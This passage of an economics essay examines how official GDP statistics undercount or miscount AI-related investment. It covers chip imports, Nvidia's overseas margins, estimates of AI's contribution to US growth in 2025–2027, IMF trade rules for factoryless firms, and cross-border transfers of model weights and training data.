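Goldman had already accepted much of this in March 2025. Its note from that month, which Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025) quotes at length, predicted that official investment figures would probably capture servers, networking hardware and data centres. Goldman's complaint was about chips that companies buy as components. BEA assumes that such chips go into products for resale, which is wrong when the buyer keeps them. Suppose a cloud company imports chips for 30 and pays its own staff 5 to build them into servers for its data centres. The servers are worth 35 as investment, so GDP should rise by 35 − 30 = 5. If statisticians record the imported chips but miss the servers, measured GDP falls by 30, because the chips are subtracted as imports but never added as investment.

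The size of this problem is uncertain, but it looks like the smaller part of Goldman's gap. Its economists attributed about $75 billion of the missing $115 billion to work in the cloud on AI models and business software. That leaves about $40 billion for everything else, close to the increase of more than $35 billion in chip supply that they had estimated in March.

The $75 billion has little to do with chips. Computing that a lab rents for training should still enter GDP as part of the model's value, though an estimate based on wages could miss it. BEA relies mainly on surveys of research spending, so it probably counts some of the $75 billion already.

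Goldman's gap hardly overlaps with Epoch AI's because Goldman first excluded foreign sales of foreign-made equipment. The March note says that revenue from other countries should not raise real US GDP, and estimates that it accounts for $130 billion of the increase since 2022. That is right for a company that makes and sells its products entirely abroad. But when a company designs its products in the United States, part of the revenue pays for American production, and Epoch AI says this part is missing.

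Goldman and Epoch AI both arrive at 0.3 percentage points, but they measure different things. Goldman's figure is AI infrastructure's total contribution to annual growth since 2022, recorded or not. Epoch AI's figure is only the unrecorded part for one company over the latest year.

### What AI investment added to growth in 2025

In 2025, several economists credited AI with most of American economic growth. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second. Growth therefore averaged 1.6 percent, and Furman's 92 percent is about 1.5 percentage points of that.

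Then Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year. According to Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year*, he said this was because imports cancel out much of the spending, which adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

In *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, the investment research firm Morningstar disputes the estimate of zero. It says the estimate leaves out data centre buildings and equipment other than computers, and spending on AI services that statisticians capitalize as intangible investment. Adding these raises the estimate to 0.4 percentage points, based on official figures. Morningstar also believes that BEA misses some investment in computing equipment, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 0.6.

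The next table lists these estimates with two others that rely on official data.

| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI investment | Imports | Percentage points of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment and software | Not subtracted | about 1.5 |
| Hatzius | 2025 | Mainly equipment | Subtracted | "basically zero" |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Same as Furman | Technology imports subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 |
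| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, computers, data centres and power facilities | Part of net computer imports subtracted | 0.14 |
| Morningstar, official figures | 2025 | Adds other data centre equipment and capitalized AI services | Subtracted | 0.4 |
| Morningstar, corrected | 2025 | Adds equipment that BEA misses | Subtracted | 0.6 |

Whether an analyst subtracts imports makes the largest difference. In the fourth quarter, the spending that Soto and colleagues track added 0.75 points and net imports subtracted 0.61, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Furman's figure fairly describes how much demand AI spending created, but it does not describe American production.

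The four quarterly figures in the table average about 0.3 points for the year. This is a rough figure because the two sources use different categories, but it is closer to Morningstar's 0.4 than to zero. It also includes much that has nothing to do with AI, because both sources count all software and ordinary office computers.

Subtracting the right imports is difficult, partly because the trade figures for computers include laptops that households buy, which do not belong in a calculation about investment. Soto and colleagues therefore count only a fraction of this trade, equal to capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods. Imports can also arrive a quarter before the investment is recorded. Goldman's economists noted in 2025 that companies had rushed to import servers before new tariffs took effect. A server that a dealer imports in March and delivers in June raises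 inventories in the first quarter and investment in the second. An analyst who subtracts imports but ignores inventories will therefore understate AI's contribution in the first quarter and overstate it in the second.

Carpinelli and colleagues also added up the growth in value added of the technology industries, which avoids having to match imports with investment. This gave 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than their investment figures. Value added also includes what the industries earn from equipment they already own, for example when a consumer pays for a chatbot. Like the other figures, it covers technology in general. Even so, household consumption added more than technology investment in each of the first three quarters, contributing 2.4 points in the third.

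### Estimates for 2026 and 2027

The contribution seems to have grown in 2026. Soto and colleagues put it at 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley estimates technology investment's share of growth over the year to the second quarter. It is 50 percent on the broadest definition, 44 percent counting only computers and software, and 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. Because some of this investment is not in AI, he puts AI's share at about a third.

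Other economists think the contribution to growth is smaller. *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, a post on Econbrowser, a blog by academic economists, says the direct effect roughly cancels out in accounting terms in every quarter except the second of 2026. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports an August note in which Goldman put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2 percent of GDP, and called claims of a very large contribution to growth exaggerated.

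As of November, Goldman expected AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027 if its own estimate of semiconductor investment is included, and 0.2 points if it is excluded. Two thirds of the 0.6 points therefore comes from chips that Goldman thinks the official investment statistics undercount.

All of these calculations take recorded exports as given, so none includes Nvidia's missing margin. Adding Epoch AI's 0.3 points would be reasonable in an estimate of how much the AI industry adds to American production, but wrong in an estimate of the effect of American AI investment, because Nvidia earns part of that margin on chips for data centres in other countries.

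### The rule for firms without factories

The sixth edition of the IMF's balance of payments manual, which sets the standards for trade statistics, already covers Nvidia's sales. It bases trade statistics on changes of ownership instead of movements across borders. When Nvidia buys a chip in Taiwan and sells it in Mexico, statisticians should therefore treat the chip as though it had passed through the United States. In the example, the United States imports the chip for $10,000, exports it for $40,000, then imports the server for $50,000. GDP rises by 50,000 + 40,000 − 60,000 = $30,000.

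The seventh edition, which the IMF released in 2025, and the 2025 SNA are more explicit. They recommend classifying companies that outsource all their production as manufacturers, and recording their overseas sales as exports of goods even if they resell the goods unchanged.

BEA considered the earlier version of the rule in 2014 and announced no plans to change its main accounts. Under its June 2026 manual, sales abroad of American-owned goods processed by foreign contractors still do not count as exports. The practical objection was the lack of data on transactions that never touch the United States. People who wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal statistics, raised a political objection, that counting goods from foreign factories as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing back to the country.

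The practical objection is strong for the whole economy, where thousands of firms may use foreign contractors. It is much weaker for chips if Epoch AI is right that a few companies account for nearly all of the gap. BEA already surveys American firms about the intellectual property they sell abroad, and it could ask the largest chip designers what they pay contractors and what they charge foreign buyers.

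The political objection is about labels, because GDP would be the same under any name. Epoch AI suggests recording the markup as an export of intellectual property to the country that makes the chips. In the example, exports would then rise by $30,000 and imports by $50,000, so GDP would still rise by $30,000 without anyone having to call Nvidia a manufacturer. This label also fits the trade itself, since the chip design is what leaves the United States. However, it departs from the international standard, and Taiwan's trade figures would disagree with the American ones unless Taiwan recorded a matching import of intellectual property.

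Either change would take years. BEA needed five years to implement the previous revision of the international standards.

### Data and weights across borders

An AI lab sending its model weights to a data centre abroad is much like Nvidia sending a chip design to TSMC. No goods cross the border, so statisticians see the transaction only if somebody pays for it. Unlike Nvidia and TSMC, the sender and receiver of weights are often parts of the same company.

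Suppose an American lab copies its weights to a subsidiary in Ireland, which runs the model in a local data centre at a cost of 40. American households pay the subsidiary 100 for access. The remaining 60 is a return on weights the lab trained in the United States. The table compares a subsidiary that pays the lab a licence fee of 60 with one that pays nothing.

| | Fee of 60 | No fee |
|---|---|---|
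| US household consumption | 100 | 100 |
| US exports | 60 | 0 |
| US imports | −100 | −100 |
| US GDP | 60 | 0 |
| Irish GDP | 40 | 100 |

Without the fee, American statisticians subtract the full 100 and never add the 60, as with Nvidia's chips. Unlike Nvidia's margin, the 60 is included in world GDP, as Irish production. The income approach (GDI) would also omit it, because the lab's profit is now in Ireland, whereas Nvidia books its profit in the United States. Among American measures, the 60 would appear only in national income, which includes what American companies earn abroad.

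Tax rules normally require companies to charge their own subsidiaries a fair price, but that price is hard to determine for model weights that nobody else can buy. Companies also have a reason to choose a price that leaves their profits where taxes are low. Evidence on intellectual property in general suggests that this incentive matters. American exports of intellectual property rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI traces about 65 percent of the increase to Ireland, Switzerland, Luxembourg and other tax havens. Those figures do not show how much of the trade is in AI. Carpinelli and colleagues say it is also unclear how the location of data centres, about half of which are in the United States by capacity, relates to the profits that cloud companies report there.

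Statisticians have an easier task when a foreign customer uses a model in an American data centre, because the customer pays an American company for a service. These payments count as exports of computer services, which Carpinelli and colleagues put at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11 percent in a year. Knightley gives $22 billion for the second quarter of 2026. He calls this figure annualised, but it fits the earlier one only if it covers a single quarter. The category also includes conventional cloud services and system design, so exports of AI alone must be smaller. Nvidia's American profits for 2025 were already larger than the whole category.

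Datasets can cause the opposite problem, in which foreign work lowers measured American GDP. Suppose a lab pays workers abroad 50 to write training examples that it will reuse for years. This should add 50 to both investment and imports, leaving GDP unchanged. But statisticians usually estimate investment in data from the wages of American employees, plus an industry-average mark-up for purchased inputs. If a lab has most of its data work done abroad, they could subtract the 50 as an import and add much less than 50 as investment.

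Weights that a foreign lab publishes for free don't cause this problem, because there is no import to subtract. If an American firm instead paid the foreign lab a licence fee of 20 and sold the same product at the same price, American GDP would be 20 lower and foreign GDP 20 higher.
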